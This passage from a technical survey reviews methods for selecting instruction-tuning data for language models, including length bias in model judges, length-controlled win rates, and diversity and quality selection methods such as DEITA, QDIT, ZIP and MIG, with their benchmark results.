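Longer responses could produce these gains in at least three ways. They contain more tokens, so 1,000 long examples provide more training data than 1,000 short ones. A model trained on long responses also writes longer answers, and the added detail may be helpful. Finally, judges may prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing.

These explanations predict different things. If extra training tokens are responsible, the advantage should disappear when subsets have equal numbers of tokens rather than examples. If the judges are responsible, the advantage should disappear on tests with checkable answers. If the detail is useful, people should prefer the longer answers too, but the advantage should shrink when the other model writes answers of similar length.

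The same problem affects LIMA's evidence for quality, since part of the "quality" its filters selected was length.

Extra tokens can't fully explain Zhao and colleagues' results, because the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples beat two models that saw more response tokens. LIMA's data has about twice as many response tokens as those 1,000 examples, and the models trained on each set ran for 15 epochs. The model trained on all of Alpaca saw about 8 million response tokens over three epochs, compared with 3.9 million for the longest 1,000. But the longest examples supplied four to five times as many tokens as the top-graded or random ones, so extra tokens could still explain much of the advantage over models trained on those sets.

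### Length-controlled win rates

Judges reward length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3% against the ordinary ones, and the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%.

They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

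$$\mathrm{logistic}\left((\alpha_m - \alpha_b) + \beta\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term is the overall difference between the models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts, and $\beta$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer changes little. The third term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

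Suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.5, $\beta$ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and the model has a 56% chance of winning. Without that term, its chance falls to 38%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

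Correcting for length can remove too much, however. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared win rates with human judgements of concise GPT-4 answers. People preferred these answers to the baseline 10.8% of the time, while the ordinary win rate was 16.0% and the length-controlled one was 35.2%. Concise answers can leave out things that people want, and a correction for length may treat that loss as bias. The study instead compares each answer with a reference of similar length, which gave 28.4% for concise answers, close to the human figure of 29.6%.

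The regression also needs data in which each model gives both longer and shorter answers than its opponent, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If almost all of a model's answers are longer, the estimate for equal lengths relies on extrapolation. This could easily happen when a model trained on the longest responses competes with one trained on a random subset.

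Diddee and Ippolito found that the longest-response rule no longer consistently beat random sampling on their four pools when they used length-controlled win rates. Only DEITA, which combines a quality score with a check for similar examples, consistently beat random sampling.

This suggests that a good part of the rule's apparent advantage came from longer answers, but the test may have been unfair to the rule. Diddee and Ippolito list a maximum training sequence length of 512 tokens, while Zhao and colleagues allowed 2,048 for their small subsets. The 1,000 longest responses in WizardLM average about 1,220 tokens, so a 512-token limit would truncate most responses of that kind.

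### Matching the length of the answers

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers similar in length. With Mistral-7B, they asked the rival models to write a set number of paragraphs. For one of the two comparisons, they also asked the model trained on the longest responses to use as few words as possible. GPT-4 was the judge:

| Opponent's training data | Win / loss, original answers (%) | Win / loss, similar lengths (%) |
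|---|---|---|
| Top-graded 1,000 from Alpaca | 67 / 15 | 45 / 32 |
| All of Alpaca | 79 / 10 | 56 / 23 |

Zhao and colleagues take this and their other checks as conclusive evidence that length bias doesn't explain their results. The model stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by about three-quarters in the first comparison and by half in the second. Length therefore seems to account for much of the original advantage, though the added instructions may also have changed the quality of the answers.

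They also asked people to compare responses while ignoring length. People preferred the model trained on the longest responses to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements, so the advantage probably wasn't entirely a quirk of model judges. But people may have found it hard to ignore length, and more detailed answers may have been more helpful.

Shen's checks suggest the same. In 33 of 50 sampled wins over the full-pool model, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 preferred the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In four other cases, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length left 94% of its verdicts unchanged, which could mean either that length hadn't influenced it or that the instruction didn't work.

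Newer judges are not clearly free of length bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias towards longer answers in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although their bias towards answers in a particular position had almost disappeared. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o showed almost no preference and Claude slightly preferred shorter answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but it used only one set of judging instructions. It is therefore safest to test the particular judge being used for length bias.

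### Matching training tokens

Tests with checkable answers avoid the judge, but not the difference in training tokens. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, compared the longest examples with random ones in pools of reasoning traces, the long workings that a model writes before its final answer. They counted the tokens in each subset:

| Test | Examples | Random: score | Random: tokens | Longest: score | Longest: tokens |
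|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of eight tests | 10,000 | 55.0 | 60 million | 58.7 | 142 million |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5,000 | 46.8 | 12 million | 48.2 | 36 million |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 3,000 | 19.4 | 39 million | 16.3 | 71 million |

The maths gain isn't due to a judge's preferences, but it may reflect extra training, because the longest traces had more than twice as many tokens as the random ones. On code, the longest traces did worse than random ones despite having nearly twice as many tokens, and they also did worse on maths when the model was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Lee and colleagues' own method, which looks for examples suited to a particular test, beat the longest traces on maths with far fewer tokens, scoring 60.7 with 87 million.

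Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 300 traces at a time. As trace length rose from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%, but total training tokens also rose eightfold. A comparison matched on total tokens would set 300 traces of 12,000 tokens against 2,400 traces of 1,500.

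The model trained on the longest traces also wrote about twice as much when solving problems. The extra text can help with reasoning, because a model may use it to check its work, but it can also be repetitive. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long traces. In one answer, the model wrote "wait" 577 times and never reached a conclusion.

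Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared long and short training examples with total tokens matched. They trained models of up to a billion parameters to detect gender bias in text, using either 171 long examples or 455 short ones, about 11,600 tokens in each case. Accuracy was 27.8% with the long examples and 29.4% with the short ones. This is little evidence about the effect of long responses, because the task is classification, so the response is presumably just a label and the extra length is in the prompt.

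A method can also build the token limit into selection. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) divides each example's score $p_i$ by a power of its length $\ell_i$,

$$\rho_i = \frac{p_i}{\ell_i^{\gamma}}$$

and adds the examples with the highest $\rho_i$ until it reaches the token budget. The recommended value of $\gamma$ is 1.6, so an example four times as long needs about nine times the score to rank equally. This is nearly the opposite of choosing the longest responses.

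### Length in other selection methods

Length can also confound comparisons between methods that don't explicitly select for it. In Li and colleagues' study of answer divergence, responses averaged 317 tokens in the 10,000-example subset chosen by IFD, 282 in the one chosen by *Superfiltering* and 115 in the one chosen by SelectIT. SelectIT had favoured long examples in Alpaca-GPT4, so a method's length bias can apparently depend on the pool. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that methods that prefer text to which the model assigns high probability favour reasoning traces with longer steps. Total cross-entropy similarly favours long responses.

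Comparing a selected subset with random examples of similar length can show whether length explains its advantage. *MADS* did this with Alpaca-GPT4, matching the lengths of the instructions. The average improvement was 2.28% for the random subset and 5.10% for the selected one, so instruction length alone didn't explain the gain. The control didn't match response lengths, which matter more here.

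*ProDS* (2025) rebuilt a selected 5% of Alpaca using the longest responses that kept the same mix of content, and performance barely changed. The longest-response rule, by contrast, changes the mix considerably. In Shen's subset of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses, 70% of the instructions used the verbs "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". Some of the rule's effect may therefore come from training on more writing tasks, and matching the number of tokens wouldn't remove that difference.

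## Selection for diversity, alone and combined with quality

A rule that scores examples separately has no control over the mix it ends up with, which is how Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses came to be mostly writing tasks. Diversity methods try to control the mix directly. They need a function $d(A)$ that gives a number to a whole subset $A$. A single example $x$ then has no diversity of its own, only a contribution to a particular subset:

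$$d(x \mid A) = d(A \cup \{x\}) - d(A)$$

For several of these functions, an example's contribution never increases as the subset grows, a property called submodularity. A greedy method starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the example that contributes most. For these functions, if adding an example also never lowers $d$, the greedy subset scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible score. This guarantee applies only to the score on $d$, and a high-scoring subset can still train a poor model.

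### Distance and clusters

Greedy k-centre, the most literal approach, adds whichever example is farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. With $\Delta$ as the distance between embeddings, the next pick from pool $D$ is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in D \setminus A}\; \min_{a \in A} \Delta(x, a)$$

Suppose six examples sit on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 50, and the method starts from 0. It first adds 50, the farthest point. It then adds 11, which is 11 away from its nearest chosen neighbour, farther than any other remaining point. The first point it adds is the most isolated in the pool. In real data, such a point could be a rare and useful task, but it could also be garbled text.

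Clustering tends to favour typical points over the outliers that maximum spread selects. The k-means algorithm divides the pool into a set number of groups, keeping points close to the mean of their group, and a selection method can then take the example nearest each mean. Suppose the pool has 1,000 examples at each of the five lower positions and still only one at 50. Starting from 0, k-centre still picks 50 next. With two clusters, k-means groups 0, 1 and 2 together and puts the outlier in with 10 and 11, so the examples nearest the means are at 1 and 11. With three clusters, the outlier would get its own cluster and be selected.

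Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, built k-centre into a training loop called DiverseEvol. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 100 random examples, used the resulting model to embed the whole pool, and added the 100 examples farthest from those already chosen. They then fine-tuned the base model again on all 200, and continued in this way up to 1,100. GPT-4 scored the answers to three sets of prompts, and the table gives each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's:

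| Pool | Vicuna prompts: random / k-centre / full pool | Koala prompts | WizardLM prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 73.1 / 79.7 / 73.8 | 53.1 / 62.3 / 57.9 | 56.0 / 62.9 / 58.7 |
| Alpaca | 75.4 / 79.2 / 73.0 | 62.3 / 67.0 / 69.5 | 58.6 / 63.1 / 61.6 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 90.2 / 91.7 / 90.3 | 77.3 / 79.0 / 80.3 | 72.0 / 73.4 / 75.0 |

Each subset score is the best from 11 sizes, so the comparison between random and k-centre is fair, but both have an advantage over the full pool, which had only one attempt. K-centre beat random sampling all nine times, by an average of 7.6 points on Dolly, 4.3 on Alpaca and 1.5 on Alpaca-GPT4. Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 contain the same instructions, so a gain from more varied instructions should have been similar on both. Part of the gain on the original Alpaca may have come from avoiding its weaker responses.

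Within each round, the printed algorithm measures distance only to examples from earlier rounds and ignores the ones it has just picked. Given points at 0, 2, 10, 11 and 50, if it started from 0 and added three in one round, it would take 50, 11 and 10, even though 10 and 11 are neighbours. True k-centre would take 2 instead of 10. This could help explain why working in rounds of 100 beat choosing everything at once (77.9 against 73.2 on the Vicuna prompts, with 1,100 examples). Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to feedback from the improving model.

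A simpler test of theirs gives more convincing evidence about diversity itself. They repeatedly drew random subsets of Dolly and kept some with low, medium and high Vendi Scores. This score, computed from the similarities between embeddings, is roughly the effective number of distinct examples. Models trained on more diverse subsets nearly always scored higher, often by more than ten points, with the largest gains between the low and medium levels. Avoiding a very repetitive subset seems to matter more than making the subset as diverse as possible.

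Clustering without any quality score has mostly matched random sampling, as it did in *Superfiltering* and in Shen's experiments.

### Facility location

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It adds up, over the whole pool, each example's similarity to its nearest chosen example:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in D} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)$$

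*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures diversity this way, using instruction embeddings, although strictly speaking the function measures coverage.

In the six-point example, if the similarity of two points is 1 divided by 1 plus their distance, the greedy method first picks 1, which is close to both 0 and 2. It then picks 11, which also represents 10, and then 50, which represents only itself. K-centre would have picked 50 before either 10 or 11. Facility location still picks the outlier eventually, but it first covers the areas with more examples.

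The drawback is the computation needed to compare huge numbers of pairs. Bukharin and colleagues used shortcuts that skip most comparisons, and selected 10,000 examples in about nine minutes on one GPU once they had the embeddings and quality scores.

### Topic tags

Embeddings can place two requests close together because they share vocabulary, even if the users want different things. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) therefore had ChatGPT tag the intentions behind each request without giving it a fixed list of tags, which produced over 100,000 distinct tags. They dropped rare tags and merged those with different spellings, such as "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval", or similar meanings, which left 6,587. They measure a subset's diversity by the share of all tags it covers, and its complexity by the average number of tags per example.

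Their selection rule sorts the pool by number of tags and works down the list, taking each example that has a tag not yet covered on that pass. At the end of the list, it clears the record of covered tags and starts again, until it has the required number of examples. From a pool of 306,000 examples in four chat datasets, it chose 6,000 that covered every tag and averaged 16.6 tags each, compared with 4.5 in the pool. LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on these scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, while Vicuna, fine-tuned from the same base model on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39.

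To isolate the effect of diversity, Lu and colleagues made subsets that averaged about five tags per example but covered different shares of the tags. Scores tended to rise with coverage but seemed to level off between 50% and 90%. A random sample of 6,000 examples covered 71.9% of the tags, and the model trained on it did about as well as one trained on a designed subset with 70% coverage. If the plateau is real, a random sample from this pool would gain little from somewhat better coverage.

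The team also built ten subsets of varying complexity, and all of them beat the random one. But each of the ten covered every tag, so they differed from the random subset in coverage as well as complexity. They may also have differed in length, since ChatGPT has more to tag in a long conversation.

### Compression

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Law*, measured redundancy with file-compression software. Compression works by finding repeated strings, so a set of similar examples shrinks more than a set of unrelated ones. The compression ratio is

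$$R(A) = \frac{\text{size of } A \text{ before compression}}{\text{size of } A \text{ after compression}}$$

and a low ratio means little repetition. Their method, ZIP, starts by shortlisting examples that have a low ratio on their own. It compresses each of these together with the subset chosen so far, and keeps the ones that give the lowest combined ratio. From these it builds a small batch one example at a time, again keeping the ratio low so that the batch doesn't repeat itself. It then adds the batch to the subset and starts the next round. ZIP needs no language model and no GPU.

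The test used a pool of 300,000 chat examples. ZIP picked 10,000, and each of the other methods selected examples until it had used the same number of tokens. The scores are from MT-Bench:

| How the subset was chosen | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Tokens per example (Mistral subsets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.85 | 7.16 | 976 |
| Centres of k-means clusters | 6.91 | 7.18 | 970 |
| *Superfiltering* | 6.12 | 6.59 | 1,579 |
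| DEITA | 6.82 | 7.11 | 2,048 |
| ZIP | 7.08 | 7.28 | 543 |

ZIP beat random sampling by 0.23 and 0.12 points out of ten, which is not much on an 80-question test. Matching the subsets by total tokens is a useful control for length, but it gave ZIP more examples than random sampling. With Mistral, the random subset must have had only about 5,600 examples. ZIP tends to select short examples, probably because a short text contains less repetition for the compression software to find.

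Compression also detects repeated strings rather than repeated meanings. It can miss a thorough paraphrase, and a page of random characters would score as highly informative. DEFLATE, which the paper gives as an example of a suitable algorithm, only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, or around 15 examples of the length ZIP selected. If ZIP uses DEFLATE, most of the existing subset does not affect whether a new example counts as redundant.

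### DEITA: score first, then skip near-duplicates

None of these measures reflects the quality of a response. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2023) introduced DEITA, a method that combines complexity, quality and diversity.

For complexity, they had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making it more demanding each time, and then rank and score all six versions together. This gave finer distinctions than scoring each version separately. Three increasingly elaborate requests for a restaurant review all got 8 out of 10 when scored separately, but 3, 4 and 5 when scored together. They then trained LLaMA-7B to predict these scores so that they could score the whole pool cheaply. They built the quality scorer the same way, but had ChatGPT improve the responses instead of making the instructions more demanding.

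DEITA multiplies the two scores and sorts the pool by the product. It then goes down the list and skips any example whose embedding has a similarity of 0.9 or more to that of an example already chosen. (The paper calls this number a distance, but if it were one, the rule would keep duplicates and reject unusual examples.) DEITA therefore promotes diversity only by excluding near-duplicates.

These results are for a pool of 300,000 chat examples:

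| Base model | Budget | MT-Bench: random | MT-Bench: DEITA | AlpacaEval: random | AlpacaEval: DEITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 6,000 | 5.84 | 6.46 | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 10,000 | 6.03 | 6.60 | 71.5% | 78.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10,000 | 5.78 | 6.79 | 65.2% | 81.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 5.89 | 7.32 | 56.9% | 81.7% |

These are some of the largest margins over random sampling in this literature, but the random baselines look weak. When trained on random examples, newer base models did no better than LLaMA-13B, and on AlpacaEval they did much worse. Yin and colleagues drew their pool from the same sources and trained Mistral-7B on roughly half as many random examples, yet it scored 6.85 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.89 here. Something in the training settings probably lowered the scores of the models trained on random examples, and it may have affected those trained on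 DEITA's examples less.

DEITA may also favor length. Its quality scorer was trained on responses that ChatGPT had been told to make more detailed, among other things. In one published example, four responses name essentially the same book about India in the 1940s, and the score rises from 2 to 5 as the description gets longer and more enthusiastic. DEITA also adds up the scores of all the turns in a conversation, so long conversations rank higher. In the ZIP comparison, which matched token counts, DEITA did no better than random sampling.

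Liu and colleagues tested the diversity step by restricting the pool to examples with roughly average scores. On the 300,000-example pool, LLaMA-13B scored 6.17 on MT-Bench with the diversity filter and 5.82 with a random subset. On a weaker pool of 100,000 examples, which included Alpaca and Dolly, the scores were 4.68 and 4.34. But elsewhere in the paper, a random draw from the whole weaker pool scored 4.93, higher than the filtered subset. The restriction may have lowered the scores, or random draws may vary that much, so a gain of a third of a point is hard to interpret.

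How well the filter works also depends on which model produces the embeddings. It worked at thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9 with embeddings from LLaMA-13B, the model being trained, but with a specialised text-embedding model, results got much worse as the threshold changed.

### QDIT: weighing quality against diversity

Bukharin and colleagues put both aims into one formula. Their method, QDIT (Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning), repeatedly adds the example with the highest value of

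$$f(x \mid A) = (1 - \alpha)\, d(x \mid A) + \alpha\, q(x)$$

where $d$ is facility location, $q$ is a quality score and $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha = 1$ this is a top-$k$ rule, and at $\alpha = 0$ quality doesn't count. Between the two there is a trade-off, but not an even one. When the team selected 3,000 examples from Alpaca, they could make the subset considerably more diverse before its average quality fell much.

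They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on subsets of five pools and used Claude 2 to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The table gives winning scores, where 1 means equal wins and losses. The last column covers the tenth of prompts on which each model's answers received the lowest reward-model scores.

| Pool | Budget | All prompts: random / quality only / QDIT | Worst tenth: random / quality only / QDIT |
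|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (1.3 million) | 10,000 | 1.14 / 1.22 / 1.23 | 1.07 / 1.18 / 1.28 |
| LMSYS-Chat (1 million) | 10,000 | 1.11 / 1.20 / 1.22 | 1.06 / 1.05 / 1.15 |
| Mixture including Alpaca and Dolly (270,000) | 10,000 | 0.90 / 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 3,000 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 1.03 | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.92 |
| Dolly (15,000) | 1,000 | 0.64 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.68 / 0.74 |

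Over all prompts, QDIT beat random sampling by about 0.1 in every pool. Except on Alpaca, most of that gain came from the quality score, and adding diversity contributed 0.03 or less. Bukharin and colleagues emphasise the worst cases, where they say diversity helps most. That holds for three of the pools, but on the mixture QDIT did slightly worse than quality alone, and on Alpaca it did no better than random sampling. The worst cases are also only a tenth of the prompts, which is a small sample.

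Their benchmark results are better evidence for diversity. In average score over six tests, including MMLU and BBH, selecting by quality alone did worse than random sampling on three of the five pools. QDIT beat random sampling by 1.0 to 2.8 points on four pools and scored 0.7 points lower on Alpaca. Adding diversity seems to have prevented some of the damage from selecting by quality alone.

Values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best, and both extremes did noticeably worse. The QDIT paper also tested two simpler ways of adding diversity. One skipped near-duplicates, much as DEITA does, and the other took the best examples from each cluster. Their average performance was only slightly lower than QDIT's, but their worst-case performance was often much lower. Skipping near-duplicates doesn't ensure that a subset covers every region of the pool, and a fixed quota per cluster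 means taking bad examples from bad clusters.

One test prompt asked for help making a short video. The QDIT subset contained a request for a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on that subset made useful suggestions. The nearest example in the quality-only subset was unrelated, and the model trained on that subset just repeated the user's requirements.

### MIG: information gain over a graph of tags

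*MIG* (Maximize the Information Gain; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses tags, as #InsTag does, but adds quality scores and accounts for overlap between tags. #InsTag counts "software development" and "C++ programming" as two separate topics. MIG connects similar tags in a graph, so that an example about one also counts partly towards the other.

Each example $i$ has a quality score $s_i$, taken from DEITA's scorers, and a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ with a 1 for each of its tags and a 0 for the rest. A matrix $M$ spreads some of each tag's credit to its neighbours in the graph. The value of a subset is

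$$E(A) = \sum_{k} \phi\Big(\Big[M \sum_{i \in A} s_i \mathbf{v}_i\Big]_k\Big), \qquad \phi(z) = z^{0.8}$$

where $k$ runs over the tags. Because $\phi$ flattens out, a tag is worth less the more credit it already has. Raising a tag's credit from 0 to 1 adds 1.00 to the total, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.50. A good example on a familiar topic can therefore still beat a poor one on a new topic. The function is submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies. Choosing 50,000 examples took less than a hundredth of the time that DEITA or QDIT needed, not counting the tagging and scoring.

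The main test used the Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 examples that the research institute Ai2 assembled for its own assistants, with a budget of 50,000. The scores below give equal weight to six tests with checkable answers and three that a model judged:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.8 | 48.5 | 57.3 |
| ZIP | 47.4 | 41.4 | 55.9 |
| #InsTag | 51.2 | 49.9 | 58.5 |
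| DEITA | 52.8 | 47.7 | 58.1 |
| QDIT | 53.1 | 48.8 | 58.5 |
| MIG | 55.3 | 51.7 | 59.8 |
| Full pool | 53.6 | – | 57.7 |

MIG beat random sampling by 3.5, 3.2 and 2.5 points. No other method in the table beat it by more than 1.4 points, which is well within the range of Xia and colleagues' random draws, and this study used only one random draw. A single test can also change the average substantially. With Mistral, DEITA's subset scored 11.6% on HumanEval, while the random subset scored 42.1%. If those scores had been equal, DEITA would have had a higher average than random sampling.

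MIG's Llama result also calls for some caution, because Chen and colleagues tried 16 versions of the graph with Llama on this pool, judged them by the same nine tests, and reported the best. The 16 scores ranged from 52.6 to 55.3, with a median of about 54.4, so a typical version led the random subset by around 2.6 points. They then used the chosen settings for Mistral and Qwen, which makes MIG's leads on those models harder to explain by tuning.

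MIG also beat random sampling on two other pools with Llama. With 50,000 examples from OpenHermes, MIG scored 48.2 and random sampling 44.3. With 6,000 from the 300,000-example chat pool, the scores were 41.8 and 39.8. Training on the full pools gave higher scores still, 49.2 and 42.2 respectively. This is the best evidence among these methods that selecting for quality and diversity together can beat random sampling. It would be stronger with more random draws and with a control for length, which is needed because DEITA's scores favour long conversations.

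### LASER: quotas for each kind of task

In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) argue that different kinds of task need different quality scores. Their pipeline, LASER, sorts examples into seven categories, such as maths, coding and factual questions. For maths, a model scores each step of the solution, and the example gets the lowest of these scores because one mistake can ruin the answer. For code, another model corrects the program, and the score depends on how much of the original it leaves unchanged. For writing tasks, the score reflects how many of the user's requirements the response meets.

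LASER multiplies each example's quality score by a difficulty score from a model trained to predict how often 18 other models would fail. It gives each category a quota, divides the category into that many clusters, and takes the best example from each. If a cluster's best example is too poor, LASER instead takes the highest-scoring example left in the category. This avoids the problem that Bukharin and colleagues found with fixed quotas for clusters.

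The pool combined eight datasets, totaling 707,000 examples, and the selection budget was 100,000 examples. Across five base models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters and 13 benchmarks, LASER's subsets gave the highest average score, ahead of uniform random sampling, selecting the longest responses, DEITA and training on the full pool. The paper's main text shows the margins only in charts. With Mistral-7B, LASER also led on length-controlled AlpacaEval but only matched random sampling on MT-Bench.

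Mirza and colleagues then built a pool in which two of the seven categories made up nearly all the examples. They expected methods that enforce diversity to do well because there was an obvious imbalance to correct. LASER corrected it and DEITA made it worse, but no method clearly beat random sampling when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 25,000 examples, and the random subset was very slightly ahead. One possible reason is that filling a quota for a scarce category means taking most of its examples, regardless of quality. The result shows that a more balanced subset isn't necessarily better, though the team tested only one kind of imbalance and warns against reading too much into it.

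### Which measure predicts performance?

If a diversity measure could predict how well a subset would work, developers could compare subsets without training on them. Yin and colleagues propose such a rule, the entropy law, which states that performance falls as the compression ratio rises, for data of similar quality and consistency. The subsets in their experiment fit this pattern, but there were only a few, all from one pool of chat data.

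The Tülu 3 results are hard to reconcile with the rule. ZIP selects for a low compression ratio, and its subsets did worst with all three base models. The losses were largest on maths and code. With Mistral-7B, ZIP scored 33.2% on GSM8K and 3.1% on HumanEval, while random sampling scored 66.3% and 42.1%. Code and worked solutions naturally repeat keywords, symbols and layout, so a compressor probably treats them as redundant even when they teach different things. The law assumes similar quality, which may not have held here, but a developer can't count on it in a mixed pool.

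*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) systematically compared existing diversity measures and, based on the results, proposed a new one called *NovelSum*. It accounts for both the distances between examples and the density of information around them. This addresses the weakness of k-centre, which gives an isolated point like the one at 50 full credit for its distance from everything else. NovelSum correlated better with the performance of fine-tuned models than earlier measures did, and a selection method based on it also performed well.

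The comparison used two base models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, evaluated on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks rely on model judges and general requests, as Yin and colleagues' test did. The study did not test whether NovelSum also predicts scores in maths and coding, where compression failed badly.

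## Selected subsets compared with random samples

Most of the results so far come from the people who invented the methods, who also chose the pool, budget, base model and benchmarks. Many of them compared their method with only one random subset. In 2024, two groups re-tested existing methods under common conditions. Xia and colleagues used very large pools and drew five random subsets from each. Diddee and Ippolito used smaller pools but varied the budget and benchmarks much more. Both groups concluded that no method reliably beats random sampling. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, and tests on newer models have complicated it further.

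### Six methods on two large pools

Xia and colleagues selected 10,000 examples at a time from OpenHermes and from the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They expected OpenHermes to be much better because WildChat's conversations are noisy and often jump between unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B for three epochs with identical settings, then averaged six scores: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU, and a strict and a loose version of IFEval. IFEval therefore makes up a third of the average.

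The team tested four quality-based methods and two diversity-based ones. They left out methods that need a stronger model as a grader, because grading pools of this size would have cost too much. LESS, one of the quality-based methods, selects data that helps with a known target task. There was no such task here, so the team used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target.

| Subset of 10,000 | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama3-8B, WildChat |
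|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of five draws | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Random, mean | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Total cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
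| No fine-tuning | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |

Of the 24 selected subsets, five scored above all five random draws for the same model and pool, nine fell within the random range and ten scored below it. If the methods were equivalent to random sampling, each subset would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five draws and the same chance of losing to all five, so about four of the 24 would score above the range and four below. The five above the range are close to the expected number, but the ten below are more than expected, so several of these methods seem to have been worse than random sampling.

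Some of the failures come from a very low score on a single test. Qwen2 scored 55.0 on GSM8K after training on the subset chosen from OpenHermes by cross-entropy, although the base model scored 72.4 and every random subset led to a score above 81. With a typical random score on GSM8K, its overall average would have been 58.6, slightly above the random mean. LESS led to a similar drop on GSM8K with WildChat, and IFD led to one on MMLU with OpenHermes. Training on 10,000 ordinary examples is unlikely to destroy that much ability, so the models may have started writing answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Xia and colleagues don't explain these drops.

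The full pool beat all 20 random subsets and all but one of the selected ones, so training on a subset of 10,000 examples usually lowered performance, however the team chose it. The gap was largest for Llama3 on OpenHermes, and GSM8K accounts for about two-thirds of it. Llama3 averaged 57.2 on that test with 10,000 random examples, 64.4 with 50,000 and 73.2 with the full pool. Qwen2's corresponding scores were 82.6, 80.6 and 80.1. Qwen2 was already much better at these problems before fine-tuning, and it seems to have had little left to learn from OpenHermes.

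Li and colleagues found a similar split between models in their 2026 study of answer divergence, which averaged results over five random seeds. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, training on the full pool beat training on 10,000 random examples by 1.1 to 1.6 points on three pools. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on the random subsets was better by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Both models had already been trained as assistants, so extra training could also have undone some of what they had learned.

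### Does diversity matter more than quality?

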